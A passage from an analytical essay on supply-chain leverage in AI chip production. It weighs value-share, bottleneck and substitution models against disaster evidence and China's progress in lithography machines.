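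Akimitsu gives HBM an index of 4,174, with about 57% for SK hynix. Those figures imply that Samsung and Micron have about 22% and 21%, in either order. The two Korean companies together have 78% or 79%, so counting by country raises the index to about 6,600. South Korea could therefore do enormous damage by withholding HBM, but it couldn't cut a buyer off completely unless the United States also stopped Micron from supplying that buyer.

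TSMC does about 90% of the packaging that accelerators need, which gives an index of 8,100. This bottleneck seems less secure than ASML's. Intel and Samsung have their own methods for joining processors to memory, and contractors such as ASE and Amkor already do part of the work. TSMC's advantages are that it has the most capacity and experience and also makes the processors. A designer who moved the packaging elsewhere would have to redesign and retest the product, and would usually still need TSMC to make the processor. Controlling packaging therefore adds less to Taiwan's leverage than the 90% suggests, because a buyer cut off from Taiwan's processors would have little to package.

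### Why a second supplier doesn't appear

Purity is the first technical barrier to new competitors for several of these inputs. Chipmakers limit some metals in their chemicals to a few parts per trillion, and a supplier needs special plants, containers and instruments to check whether it has met the limit. A supplier's mistake can also be expensive for the chipmaker. In early 2019, a flawed batch of photoresist spoiled wafers at TSMC and cut that quarter's revenue by about $550 million.

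Much of the necessary knowledge is also unpublished. A competitor might find the ingredients of a resist in a patent, but not how to make the thousandth batch behave exactly like the first. Suppliers learn that over years of adjusting the product with each chipmaker. A competitor can't learn much of it by analyzing a sample either, because the difficulty is mostly in the manufacturing process.

A new supplier then has to pass the customer's approval tests. The chipmaker runs wafers with the new material, checks the yield, and then tests whether the finished chips last. This can take a year or more, and a supplier that changes its recipe or plant may have to repeat the tests. Even Samsung, which had led the memory business for decades, struggled to get approval. It announced a 12-layer version of its HBM3E memory in early 2024 but reportedly didn't pass Nvidia's tests until September 2025.

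The small size of the market may be the biggest obstacle to new suppliers of the cheaper inputs. Suppose all buyers spend a total of $500 million a year on a material. A newcomer spends $300 million on research and a plant, passes the tests after five years and wins a fifth of the market. If it makes a 30% profit on its $100 million of sales, it earns $30 million a year. It would need another ten years to recover its money, ignoring interest, and the existing supplier could cut prices at any time. A large chemical company can usually find a better investment for $300 million.

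Customers have a reason to want a second supplier, as insurance, but each would prefer that somebody else paid for it. They also save very little by switching. If a material makes up a thousandth of the cost of a chip, even a 20% discount lowers that cost by only 0.02%, and the chipmaker has to risk its yield to get it. The low price therefore helps protect the monopoly. (What a buyer would lose if the material stopped coming is another matter, and could be far more than its price.)

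This explanation doesn't fit every item in the table. EUV scanners and HBM have large markets, but decades of engineering and the cost of catching up make it hard for new suppliers to enter. The small markets for film and glass cloth are becoming less of an obstacle, because the AI boom is raising sales and causing shortages, which give competitors a reason to invest.

### Concentrated inputs that matter little

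The main objection to the bottleneck view is that high concentration is common and often harmless. According to the database Lin describes, which Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory maintains, Japan has 88% of the market for wafer handlers, the equipment that moves wafers around. That share alone puts the index by country at 7,744 or more, almost as high as TSMC's in advanced packaging. But the database describes wafer handlers as "relatively less complex", and companies in the United States, South Korea, Taiwan, France and China make them too. A Japanese export ban would be a nuisance and could delay new factories for a while, but those companies could probably expand production.

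Wafer handlers differ from tracks in whether other suppliers' products are good enough for advanced chips. The other suppliers' wafer handlers probably are, or soon could be, but their less advanced tracks aren't. Market share can't distinguish wafer handlers from tracks, where Japan has 96%. Counting the countries with other suppliers doesn't help either, since there are several for both products. Finding out whether the alternatives are good enough means asking process engineers, which is slower than looking up shares and may be why lists of chokepoints are so long.

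Tracing where an input goes can also show that AI chips depend on it indirectly. In Lin's data, two Japanese companies make 91% of electron-beam lithography tools. These tools draw patterns far too slowly to mass-produce chips, but mask makers use them to write the masks needed for every chip printed with a scanner.

Tracing works in the other direction for gallium. Akimitsu gives it an index of 9,804, the second highest in the study after EUV scanners, because China produces about 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium as a by-product of refining aluminum ore. Akimitsu treats gallium as a leading example of a cheap input that a chip can't do without, which is true of some chips. Phone makers use gallium arsenide in radio components, and gallium nitride is valuable in radar and power converters.

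The processors and memory in AI accelerators are made of silicon, and gallium isn't a basic ingredient. Chipmakers adjust silicon's electrical properties mainly with boron, phosphorus and arsenic. If China stopped all gallium exports, as it has already tried with the United States, TSMC could keep making accelerators. The data centers around them might have more trouble, since some of their optical links and power supplies contain gallium, but operators could replace many of those parts with silicon or indium phosphide versions, with some loss of performance.

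Akimitsu argues that the markets in the study are real bottlenecks because each covers a single step that users can't avoid. This is convincing for EUV scanners, but whether users can avoid gallium depends on the product, and an accelerator's processor and memory don't need it. The study's tables of chip steps omit photoresist, mask blanks and substrate film, all of which an accelerator needs.

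## Whether losing a cheap input can cost more than its price

Even when an accelerator needs an input, the value-share and bottleneck views differ on how much damage losing it would do. On the value-share view, the damage should be roughly proportional to what buyers spend on the input, so a country that sells a few hundred million dollars' worth of film or glass cloth could do little harm by stopping. On the bottleneck view, the damage depends on the value of what buyers make with the input, and the input's price hardly matters. Economic theory supports either view, depending on how much one assumes buyers can adjust.

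### What a small change in productivity costs

The value-share view can draw on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. It concerns an input that becomes slightly harder to make, so that the same labor and materials yield less of it. Elliott and Jackson (2025), in *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks*, prove a version for a world economy with many countries:

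∂ log(GDP) / ∂ log(A) = p × y / GDP

Here A is the productivity of the input's producers, p is its price and y is the quantity they make, so p × y is total spending on the input. If that spending equals 0.1% of GDP, a 10% fall in productivity lowers GDP by about 0.01%. The loss is small because the economy can maintain supply of the input by using about 10% more labor and materials to make it, which raises spending on it by only about 10%.

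The theorem assumes that the change is small, that markets are competitive, and that workers and materials move to wherever they are needed, with nobody left idle. It also assumes that no unaffected producer sells the same thing at the same price. If one does, the formula gives the most the economy can lose. For larger changes the formula is usually only an approximation, because spending on the input changes as the input gets scarcer. Carvalho and Tahbaz-Salehi (2019) survey research on production networks, including when shocks to single firms or industries can move a whole economy.

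Even where Hulten's theorem holds, it doesn't quite justify using value-added shares, because it weights an input by total spending on it. Chipmakers spent about $52 billion on materials in 2019, so by Hulten's formula a 10% fall in the productivity of materials makers would cost the world about $5 billion. This is more than three times the estimate based on their value added, but still small next to the value of the chips.

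A similar rule applies to the cost of a single product. Akimitsu uses it to work out how much a supplier of AI hardware inputs could hurt buyers by raising its price:

∂ log(C) / ∂ log(p) = p × x / C

C is the cost of making one unit of the product, and x is the amount of the input in it. The right-hand side is the input's cost share, the fraction of the product's cost spent on that input. If a manufacturer uses fixed amounts of everything, a 10% rise in the price of an input with a 2% cost share adds 0.2% to the cost of the product. If the manufacturer can switch to something else, a large price rise adds less than it would with fixed amounts.

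The cost-share rule implies that the supplier of a very cheap input can't do much harm by raising its price. Akimitsu concludes that the danger comes from losing the input altogether, because a manufacturer that can't get an essential material can't make the product at any price. The rule can't measure that danger, since it describes a buyer who pays more and still gets the input. Hulten's theorem has the same limit, because it describes producers who can make up the shortfall with more labor and materials.

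Former US Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers made this point about electricity in a 2013 speech that Elliott and Jackson quote. Electricity was about 4% of the economy, so an economist who relied on spending shares would conclude that losing 80% of it could reduce output by only about 3%. Summers thought it obvious that there wouldn't be much of an economy without electricity.

### What happens when nobody can adjust

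Elliott and Jackson model losses of this kind. They start with an economy in equilibrium, reduce the output of one or more inputs, and compare the effects over four time horizons.

| Horizon | Suppliers and prices | Workers | Recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short run | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Medium run | Flexible | Fixed | Fixed |
| Long run | Flexible | Flexible | Fixed |
| Very long run | Flexible | Flexible | Flexible |

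A producer's recipe lists how much of each input it needs to make one unit of output. In the short run, a producer that doesn't have enough of one input can't make up for it with more of another input or more workers. It also can't outbid other customers, because contracts fix prices. A supplier with too little to sell cuts every customer's delivery by the same percentage.

An algorithm then traces the shortage through the economy:

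1. Record how much of each input every producer normally receives.
2. Reduce the output of the affected producers to a fraction λ of its normal level, and reduce their deliveries to each customer in proportion.
3. For each customer, work out what fraction of its normal supply of each input still arrives. Its output falls to the smallest of these fractions.
4. Reduce that customer's own deliveries in proportion, and repeat the calculation for the producers it supplies.
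5. Stop when nothing changes any more.

Suppose a substrate maker gets all its usual copper and glass but only 80% of its usual film. It can then make only 80% of its usual number of substrates. The packaging firm gets all its processors and memory but only 80% of its substrates, so it finishes only 80% of its usual number of accelerators. The remaining processors and memory sit unused, and some workers have nothing to do.

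The losses from separate shortages don't add up in this model. If memory deliveries also fell by 10%, accelerator output would still be 80% of normal, because film would remain the scarcer input. This affects how we should count chokepoints, because if two countries could each stop production by withholding an essential input, the second to do so would not reduce output further.

Some supply chains contain loops. For example, lithography machines contain chips made with other lithography machines. A shortage can then travel around the loop, reducing output a little more with each pass. Elliott and Jackson prove that the algorithm still converges to the most the economy can produce under the short-run constraints.

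They also derive a simple upper limit on the loss:

lost share of GDP ≤ (1 − λ) × (value of all final goods that use the input) / GDP

The final goods include those that use the input indirectly, through other parts. The economy loses the full amount if the shortage affects all producers of the input equally and all makers of a given product need the same inputs.

Elliott and Jackson's main example is a $500 billion market for integrated circuits. In the long run, a 5% fall in productivity costs about $25 billion, which is 5% of spending on the circuits. In the short run, a 5% shortage stops production of 5% of the goods that contain them. Elliott and Jackson put the value of those goods at around $5 trillion, so the loss is about $250 billion, ten times the long-run cost.

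The difference between the two figures comes partly from how the lost supply is modeled, and not just from assuming that buyers find it hard to substitute other inputs. Suppose a factory closes for three months and a quarter of a year's supply is lost. A standard model could treat this as a 25% fall in productivity, and the factory would respond by using more labor to keep up production, which a closed factory can't do. At least from the buyer's point of view, a supplier whose government has forbidden it to export can't make up the loss this way either.

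### A $5 film in a $30,000 accelerator

The gap between an input's price and the cost of losing it can be much larger when the input is very cheap. Suppose, for illustration, that manufacturers make a million accelerators a year, each of which sells for $30,000 and contains $5 of insulating film. They spend $5 million on film and sell $30 billion of accelerators.

If the price of film rises tenfold, the film for each accelerator costs $50 instead of $5. The extra $45 raises the accelerator's price by 0.15% if everyone along the supply chain passes on the increase. A company spending $1 billion on accelerators would pay an extra $1.5 million, which would be unwelcome but wouldn't change its plans.

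If the price instead stays the same but a fifth of the film disappears, and nobody has a stockpile or a substitute, manufacturers make 200,000 fewer accelerators. The missing film is worth $1 million and the lost output is worth $6 billion, or $6,000 for every $1 of missing film.

The ratio of 6,000 is $30,000 divided by $5. The smaller the film's share of cost, the less a price rise hurts and the larger the loss per dollar of missing film. But the film's low price doesn't increase the total loss. If film cost $50 per accelerator, losing a fifth of it would still cost $6 billion, and only the ratio would fall, to 600. The price of a cheap input is therefore a poorer guide to how much losing it would cost.

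The low price means that the supplier loses less revenue from a cut-off. The film maker gives up $1 million of sales, while its customers and their customers bear nearly all of the damage. Hirschman described this kind of imbalance, and Elliott and Jackson define one country's power over another by comparing the losses on each side.

The $6 billion probably overstates the lasting harm to accelerator makers. They could store the unused processors and memory and assemble them when film supplies recovered, if the packaging plants had spare capacity. If the plants were running at full capacity, as they have been during the AI boom, accelerator makers would never recover much of the missed production. AI companies would also keep the accelerators they already had, so their total computing power would grow more slowly instead of falling by a fifth.

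The calculation works for materials such as film and photoresist, but not for machines that a chipmaker already owns. A ban on sales of new EUV scanners would barely reduce the chipmaker's output at first. The damage would come later, when it couldn't expand or replace worn-out machines, or sooner if the ban also covered parts and servicing.

### Losses after natural disasters

Natural disasters can help test these ideas because they interrupt some firms' production for reasons unrelated to their customers' sales. In *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016) studied 41 US disasters between 1978 and 2013 that each caused more than $1 billion of damage. Listed US companies must name any customer that accounts for more than 10% of their sales, and Barrot and Sauvagnat used these reports to match suppliers with their customers.

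"Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks" compared the sales growth of 2,051 customer firms with and without a disaster in the county where one of their suppliers had its headquarters. It left out customers and suppliers within 300 miles of each other, so that the same disaster was unlikely to have hit both. A disaster reduced the suppliers' own sales growth by around 4 percentage points for several quarters. Their customers' growth then fell by 2 to 3 points, from an average of about 10%. Disasters that struck former or future suppliers had no such effect, which suggests that the interrupted supply caused the loss.

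The affected suppliers accounted for only about 2.5% of their customers' costs. If a supplier with that share delivers 4% less, the missing goods are worth about 0.1% of the customer's costs. Barrot and Sauvagnat found losses 20 to 30 times as large. These losses were about half to three-quarters of the 4% maximum in the short-run model, much closer to that limit than to the 0.1% that spending on the inputs would suggest.

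Some of the gap may come from missing data. The reporting rule leaves out suppliers that made only a small share of their sales to the customer, and a disaster may have hit some of them too. But Barrot and Sauvagnat got similar results with a different set of supplier links, so missing data probably isn't the whole explanation.

Their most useful comparison for chip inputs is between specific suppliers, whose products are hard to replace, and nonspecific ones. They first counted suppliers as specific if their industry mainly sold differentiated products instead of standard goods traded on exchanges. They also tried two other measures, high research spending and many patents. The table shows how much customers' sales growth fell after a disaster hit each kind of supplier. The ranges come from different statistical controls.

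| Measure of specificity | Specific supplier (points) | Nonspecific supplier (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Differentiated products | 4.3 to 5.0 | 0.2 |
| Research spending | 3.2 to 3.9 | 1.1 to 1.8 |
| Patents | 3.4 to 3.9 | 1.6 to 2.0 |

Specific and nonspecific suppliers accounted for nearly the same share of their customers' costs, and the disasters did not hit the specific ones harder. If losses depended on spending, they would be roughly equal in the two columns. The difference in losses supports the bottleneck view, but only for inputs that are hard to replace. Customers lost very little when the input was a standard product, so a country that supplied most of such a product might not have much leverage.

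The customers' sales didn't rebound above their usual level afterward, so on average they had lost sales rather than postponed them. Their share prices also fell by about 1%. Other suppliers of the same customers lost 3.8 points of growth even though no disaster had hit them, as we would expect if a manufacturer that lacked one part also bought fewer of the others.

Altogether, for each $1 of sales the suppliers lost, their customers lost $2.40, far less than the $6,000 in the film example. The $2.40 is an average that includes standard products and inputs much more expensive than film, so the ratio for a particular input could still be far higher. But the average is a reason to treat the film example as a worst case.

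Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) studied the effects across Japan of the March 2011 earthquake, which also caused a tsunami and the Fukushima nuclear accident. They used a credit-reporting agency's records on about 750,000 firms, including some 21,000 in the disaster area, and compared firms by how many supply links separated them from that area.

In the following year, growth fell by 3.8 percentage points at firms with a supplier in the disaster area and by 3.1 points at firms with a customer there. It also fell by 2.8 points at customers of the disaster-area firms' customers and by 2.1 points at suppliers of their suppliers. In a separate comparison, firms in the disaster area grew 3.3 points less than firms elsewhere, so having a supplier there was apparently about as harmful as being there.

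The four worst-hit prefectures produced 4.6% of Japan's output. Their growth rate fell by 2.2 percentage points, which by itself would have reduced national growth by about 0.1 percentage points. Using a model fitted to the firms' records, Carvalho and colleagues estimate that the disaster reduced national growth by 0.47 percentage points. In the model, the reduction would have been 0.21 points without supply links between the disaster area and the rest of the country, so those links more than doubled the damage.

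This is good evidence that losses spread through supply chains, but weaker evidence about cheap inputs. The records show which firms traded with each other, not how much they bought. The region also made a broad mix of products, and electricity shortages affected firms outside it, although Carvalho and colleagues accounted for the shortages when checking their results.

They also found that firms could substitute one input for another to a limited extent over a year. Barrot and Sauvagnat's results, which cover single quarters, fit a model in which firms can hardly substitute at all. Elliott and Jackson think the difference supports their account, because firms have more time to find other suppliers in a year than in a quarter.

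An export ban on a chip input could do more damage than these disasters, because it could stop every supplier in a country at once. In half of Barrot and Sauvagnat's cases, the disaster affected 8% or less of the supplier's industry by sales. Customers often had other firms to turn to and still lost sales. On the economics site VoxEU, the two economists suggested that their results would plausibly extend to other interruptions at single firms, such as strikes. But governments often threaten export bans for months beforehand, which gives buyers more time to prepare than a disaster does.

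### Why losses can stay below the limit

A buyer with several sources of an input loses less than the short-run limit. If a packaging firm gets half its film from each of two suppliers and one of them cuts deliveries by 20%, the firm is short by 10%. It still loses that 10% because, in Elliott and Jackson's short run, the other supplier can't increase its deliveries. If SK hynix stopped selling HBM, a buyer that divided its orders in line with market shares would lose 57% of its HBM until Samsung and Micron could make more. Loops in the supply chain can further reduce the benefit of a second source.

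Globalization has made this kind of protection less common. Elliott and Jackson show that when transport is cheap enough, each good comes from its lowest-cost producer. There are then fewer producers that could fail, but the failure of any one does more damage. Chip materials are light for their value and cheap to ship, so it isn't surprising that a few Japanese plants supply so many of them.

The limit is also too high if some manufacturers can make the product with a different mix of inputs. Huawei, for example, plans to put slower memory in about half of its 2026 AI chips, although those chips will be worse. Manufacturers can sometimes use less of an input as well. If heavy rare earths doubled in price, makers of some magnets would use about 43% less of them, according to a US Department of Energy estimate that Akimitsu cites. Chipmakers probably couldn't make similar cuts to photoresist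 or substrate film, because a thinner or less even layer could ruin the product.

Prices can reduce the loss by moving scarce inputs to their most valuable uses. Suppose the film maker sells $5 million of film for the million accelerators and another $5 million for ten million PC processors, which cost $300 each and contain 50 cents of film. A fifth of the film then disappears. If every customer gets 20% less, the economy loses $6.6 billion of output. If accelerator makers can outbid the makers of PC processors, accelerator output doesn't fall, and the economy loses only four million PC processors worth $1.2 billion.

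This is roughly what Elliott and Jackson mean by the medium run, in which prices and deliveries can change but workers and production recipes can't. They point out that during the pandemic, a shortage of basic chips, some costing only a few cents, stopped car production. With flexible prices, the shortage should have fallen more on cheap toys and similar goods, but they leave open how far that happened. Competition between phone and accelerator makers for Nittobo's glass cloth suggests that AI companies would do well when competing for scarce inputs, since they can afford to pay far more.

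Redirecting supplies works only if the input has less valuable uses. Nearly all HBM goes into accelerators and similar chips, so little can be redirected from other uses. A government can also ban sales to another country's AI chipmakers while allowing sales to that country's phone companies, and then try to stop the phone companies from passing the material on.

Finally, a buyer can keep a stock. A month's supply covers a 20% shortage for five months, but a complete cut-off for only one. Cheap inputs are cheap to stockpile. A year's film for the million accelerators would cost $5 million and protect $30 billion of sales. But some materials, including photoresist, spoil too quickly to store for long. Elliott and Jackson add that competition discourages firms from holding more than they need for normal production, since a rival without the extra stock has lower costs while supplies keep coming.

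## The case that leverage lasts only until the input is replaced

Stockpiles only postpone the loss from a cut-off, but the delay gives buyers time to find another supplier, redesign the product or learn to make the input themselves. Under the third view, leverage is therefore only the loss that a target would still suffer after adjusting. A government can put up with a shortage if it expects a replacement within a year, but may prefer to make concessions if it expects to wait 15 years.

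Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, turn this view into a measure of power. In their model, a dominant country, the "hegemon", threatens to withhold inputs from foreign firms unless they do something costly, such as restricting their trade with a third country. A firm refuses if complying would cost it more than losing the inputs, so the hegemon's power over the firm is

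power = log V − log V°

Here V is the firm's profit with all its inputs, and V° is its profit without the hegemon's inputs, after it switches to the best mix it can still buy. For small losses, the difference is roughly the percentage of profit the firm would lose. The difference is also the upper limit on how costly the hegemon's demands can be. Elliott and Jackson's short-run model allows no switching, so the two approaches can produce very different results for the same cut-off.

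### Why the last few percent of supply matter most

Suppose a buyer gets an input from several suppliers whose versions are similar but not identical. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily the buyer switches between them. If σ is 3 and one supplier raises its price by 1%, the buyer's purchases from that supplier fall by about 3% relative to its purchases from the others. The input's price index is the lowest cost of getting one unit's worth from the whole mix. In the model that trade economists usually use,

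P = (a₁p₁^(1−σ) + a₂p₂^(1−σ) + ...)^(1/(1−σ))

where p₁ is the first supplier's price, a₁ is a weight for how well its version suits the buyer, and σ is greater than 1. A supplier's share of the buyer's spending equals its own term divided by the sum of all the terms. If suppliers with a combined share w stop selling, the sum falls to 1 − w times its old value, and the price index rises by the factor

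(1 − w)^(−1/(σ−1))

Clayton and colleagues write the share as ω. They apply the formula to a country's foreign suppliers and add a step in which firms can turn to domestic producers. The table gives the factor for three elasticities. Their paper uses an elasticity of 1.78 for financial services and 6 for everything else.

| Share of supply lost | σ = 1.78 | σ = 3 | σ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
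| 85% | 11 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 19 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 95% | 47 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 99% | 367 | 10 | 2.5 |

In this calculation, the input becomes more expensive because the buyer has to rely on versions it had mostly passed over, not because the remaining suppliers raise their prices. If the buyer loses every supplier, the factor is infinite.

Power therefore rises disproportionately as control approaches 100%. With σ = 3, a fall in a hegemon's share from 95% to 85% reduces the factor from 4.5 to 2.6, while a fall from 50% to 40% reduces it only from 1.4 to 1.3. Clayton and colleagues conclude that a little diversification could make countries much more secure if it is in inputs that a hegemon almost completely controls. They also warn hegemons against overusing such control, because other countries will respond by building alternatives.

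Clayton and colleagues estimate power for whole economies. They find that American power comes largely from financial services, where the United States and its allies often supply more than 80% or 90% of other countries' imports, and that Chinese power comes almost entirely from manufactured goods. They acknowledge that such broad categories can hide narrower ones, such as minerals for chipmaking, in which a country has much more control.

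### When a cheap input still matters

Such price rises add more to the cost of a finished product when the input is a larger share of that cost and when the manufacturer can't easily use something else. The next table is for an input that makes up 1% of a product's cost, with σ = 3 between its suppliers. In the third column, the manufacturer can't switch to other inputs, while in the fourth it can do so as easily as it switches between suppliers.

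| Share of supply lost | Input's price index | Product's cost, fixed recipe | Product's cost, flexible recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 times | +0.4% | +0.3% |
| 90% | 3.2 times | +2.2% | +0.5% |
| 99% | 10 times | +9% | +0.5% |
| 99.99% | 100 times | +99% | +0.5% |
| 100% | Infinite | No production | +0.5% |

Cutting off a cheap input usually has little effect on the product's cost. The cost rises sharply only if the manufacturer can't do without the input and the hegemon controls nearly all of it. If the hegemon controls 90% of an indispensable input, cutting it off still adds only about 2% to the cost. On this view, the value-share approach is roughly right about cheap inputs except for a few, where the bottleneck view is right.

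The formula can understate the damage to AI chipmaking because it assumes the remaining suppliers can sell any amount at their old prices. If the two Korean memory makers stopped selling HBM, the price index would slightly more than double under the formula with σ = 3. But Micron would have to make almost five times as much HBM to replace them, which would take years of construction.

The formula can also overstate the lasting damage, because it treats the hegemon's share (w) and the elasticity of substitution (σ) as fixed. Over time, new suppliers reduce the hegemon's share, and buyers who have tested alternatives can switch more easily. Even if the hegemon's share stays at 95%, raising σ from 1.78 to 6 reduces the factor from 47 to 1.8. Clayton and colleagues call the elasticity notoriously difficult to estimate, and they use values for whole sectors. Any value for photoresist or lithography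 machines would be little more than a guess, so it is more useful to ask engineers how long replacement would take.

### How quickly a cut-off takes effect

Replacement time matters less if the target country can keep producing while it works on a replacement. Suppose a country has 100 lithography machines, buys 20 more each year and has only a few weeks' supply of photoresist. Suppose also that a tenth of its machines would fail each year without the manufacturer's parts and engineers. The table shows how many machines it could use after each kind of cut-off if it found no replacement.

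| What foreign suppliers withhold | After three months | After one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 105 | 120 | 200 |
| New machines | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| New machines, parts and servicing | 97 | 90 | 59 |
| Photoresist | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Cutting off materials takes effect by far the fastest, but materials are sometimes easier to replace than machines. South Korea, for example, found other sources for some of the chemicals that Japan restricted in 2019.

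Five years into a ban on new machines, the country in the example has as many machines as it started with, but half as many as it would have had without the ban. Such a ban is a poor way to force a quick concession, though it works better for limiting a rival's growth. It also gives the target country's engineers years to work on a replacement while its fabs keep earning money.

It is hard to predict how fast machines would fail without parts and servicing. Fabs might hire the manufacturer's former engineers, or strip some machines for parts to keep others running. They could also reserve the machines in the best condition for the most valuable chips, so AI chip production might fall much later than total production.

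### What China makes with imported machines

Lithography in China is a long test of how far a country under export controls can adjust. Under US pressure, the Netherlands has blocked sales of EUV machines to China since 2019. It later restricted the better models of the next most advanced type, immersion machines. These shine 193-nanometer deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through a layer of water that helps focus it on the wafer.

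Chinese chipmakers adjusted by getting more out of immersion machines through multipatterning, in which a fab splits a dense pattern into several sparser ones and prints them one after another on the same layer. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) points out that SMIC used this method to make and sell 7-nanometer chips in 2022. The report, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, argues for tighter controls.

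Multipatterning is slow and expensive. A 7-nanometer chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and a fab without EUV has to print the dozen or so most demanding layers two to four times. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese fabs need 1.5 to 2 times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC needs with EUV. They put the cost of SMIC's 5-nanometer process at 40% to 50% above TSMC's, with as few as 20% of the chips working. Every extra exposure must also line up with the earlier ones, so Chinese fabs try to upgrade the alignment of their existing machines. Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools* reports that a small improvement can raise yields across dozens of layers.

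But China has many of these machines. ASML shipped 129 of these immersion machines in 2024, and Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that about 90 went to Chinese buyers. Each could in theory make 2.4 million exposures a year. At roughly 100 exposures per finished wafer, 90 machines running nonstop could process about 2 million 7-nanometer wafers a year. Older machines could handle the easier layers, which would bring the total closer to Fedasiuk and Torres's estimate of several million.

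Huawei reportedly aims to make 1.6 million processor dies in 2026. If a wafer holds 80 large dies and only 20% of them work, Huawei needs 100,000 wafers, about a twentieth of what those 90 machines could theoretically process. Real fabs don't run nonstop, and they use most of their immersion machines to make chips for phones, cars and memory. Even so, the number of machines probably doesn't limit Huawei's output in 2026, which fits Epoch AI's finding that HBM is the tightest limit. The lack of EUV mainly makes the chips slower and more expensive.

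This substantial adjustment did not replace foreign lithography. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes China's 7-nanometer chips to ASML machines that its chipmakers had stockpiled before restrictions took effect. SMIC had replaced one Dutch machine with another, so its progress is stronger evidence of a gap in the ban than of how quickly China can build its own machines.

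### Chinese immersion machines

China began making immersion machines in 2026, with the state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna leading the work, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). Aishengna was founded in 2023 and has taken in teams from Yuliangsheng, a start-up linked to Huawei, and SMEE, China's oldest lithography company. It plans to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027 for customers that include SMIC and the memory maker CXMT. ASML makes about 130 a year (James, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, 2026).

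DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported in July that Aishengna had delivered its first five machines, for tests of 28-nanometer production. Three months later, Chiu (2026), in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, still expected the first delivery to leading chipmakers later in the year and judged the machines not yet ready for production. The reports conflict on delivery, but neither describes a fab using the machines to make chips in volume. In July, JP Morgan analysts also distinguished testing from volume production, which requires a machine to align layers accurately, work quickly and stay reliable over thousands of wafer runs.

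Even a good Chinese lithography machine would leave China dependent on foreign suppliers. Killian (2026) reports in *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* that the new machines still need critical foreign parts, mostly from Japan. James (2026) reports in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* that Chinese companies supply less than 1% of the photoresist for immersion lithography. Without imported photoresist, a fab full of Chinese scanners would stop within weeks or months. A successful Chinese machine might therefore shift leverage from the Netherlands to Japan.

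The nonlinearity result implies that even 20 Chinese machines a year could be important for the work they can do, since they would equal more than a fifth of the roughly 90 immersion machines that Chinese firms bought from ASML in 2024. A scanner that prints 28-nanometer layers gives car-chip makers an alternative and frees some ASML machines for AI chips. But foreign suppliers would still control the entire supply of machines for the hardest layers of a 7-nanometer processor.

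### When China might catch up

*A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, by the AI Futures Project, a US group that makes forecasts about AI, uses ASML's history to estimate when Chinese lithography machines will enter large-scale commercial production. It covers immersion machines good enough for 7-nanometer chips and EUV machines good enough for 5-nanometer chips.

One method compares products. The researchers judge Yuliangsheng's 2025 immersion prototype to be about as good as ASML's machines of 2007. ASML took another eight years to sell a machine capable of 7-nanometer work, and TSMC began commercial 7-nanometer production three years after that. At the same pace, China would have such a machine in 2033 and begin commercial production in 2036. The other method compares whole industries. EUV took 23 years to go from the founding of an American research consortium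 in 1997 to TSMC's first commercial 5-nanometer chips in 2020. The researchers add those 23 years to either 2015, when China made EUV a national goal, or 2021, when serious development began, which gives 2038 or 2044.

| Chinese machine | Industry comparison | Product comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion, for 7-nanometer chips | 2032 to 2038 | 2033 to 2036 |
| EUV, for 5-nanometer chips | 2038 to 2044 | 2037 to 2039 |

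The investment bank UBS is more optimistic about immersion, expecting high-volume Chinese production in two to five years, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (September 2026). This doesn't necessarily contradict the later dates, because a machine can reach volume production without being good enough for 7-nanometer chips. The two forecasts mostly agree on EUV, since UBS thinks China is unlikely to develop an EUV machine within ten years.

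AI Futures Project's ranges look more precise than they are, because all the evidence comes from one company, ASML. Chinese engineers can skip the dead ends that ASML spent years on, such as using xenon instead of tin to produce the light. ASML also had to persuade suppliers that EUV would be profitable, while the Chinese state can fund the work itself. AI could speed up simulation and help write control software, although engineers would still have to test materials and machines physically. AI Futures Project treats the size of that speedup as one of the largest uncertainties. But ASML worked with suppliers that were already among the world's best, and with chipmakers more experienced than SMIC is now.

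China's most advanced known EUV machine is a prototype that a state-run project completed in early 2025. According to Reuters, it fills nearly a whole factory floor and produces EUV light, but it hadn't made a working chip. Its builders used parts from older ASML machines and parts bought second-hand through intermediaries, and about 100 recent graduates take components apart and rebuild them. The target for working chips is 2028, though James considers 2030 more likely. Making working chips would still be far from commercial production. Chipmakers began using EUV commercially in 2019, 13 years after ASML shipped its first demonstration machines.

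In October 2026, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source that it says contains 90% Chinese-made components. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that it produces 15 watts. ASML's first machines for volume production used about 250. Photoresist needs a certain dose of light, so a source with 6% of the power would take roughly 17 times as long to expose each wafer. The company expects a commercial product in three to five years.

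Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) were skeptical of China's reported progress. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suggested that China may publicize prototypes to persuade the United States and its allies that controls are pointless. He said China had announced a DUV machine a few years earlier, but he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. State-funded projects also need to show results to keep their funding. Announcements are therefore weak evidence of how long it will take China to replace foreign machines. SMIC choosing to make real products on Chinese machines would be better evidence.

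### ASML's engineers and the installed machines

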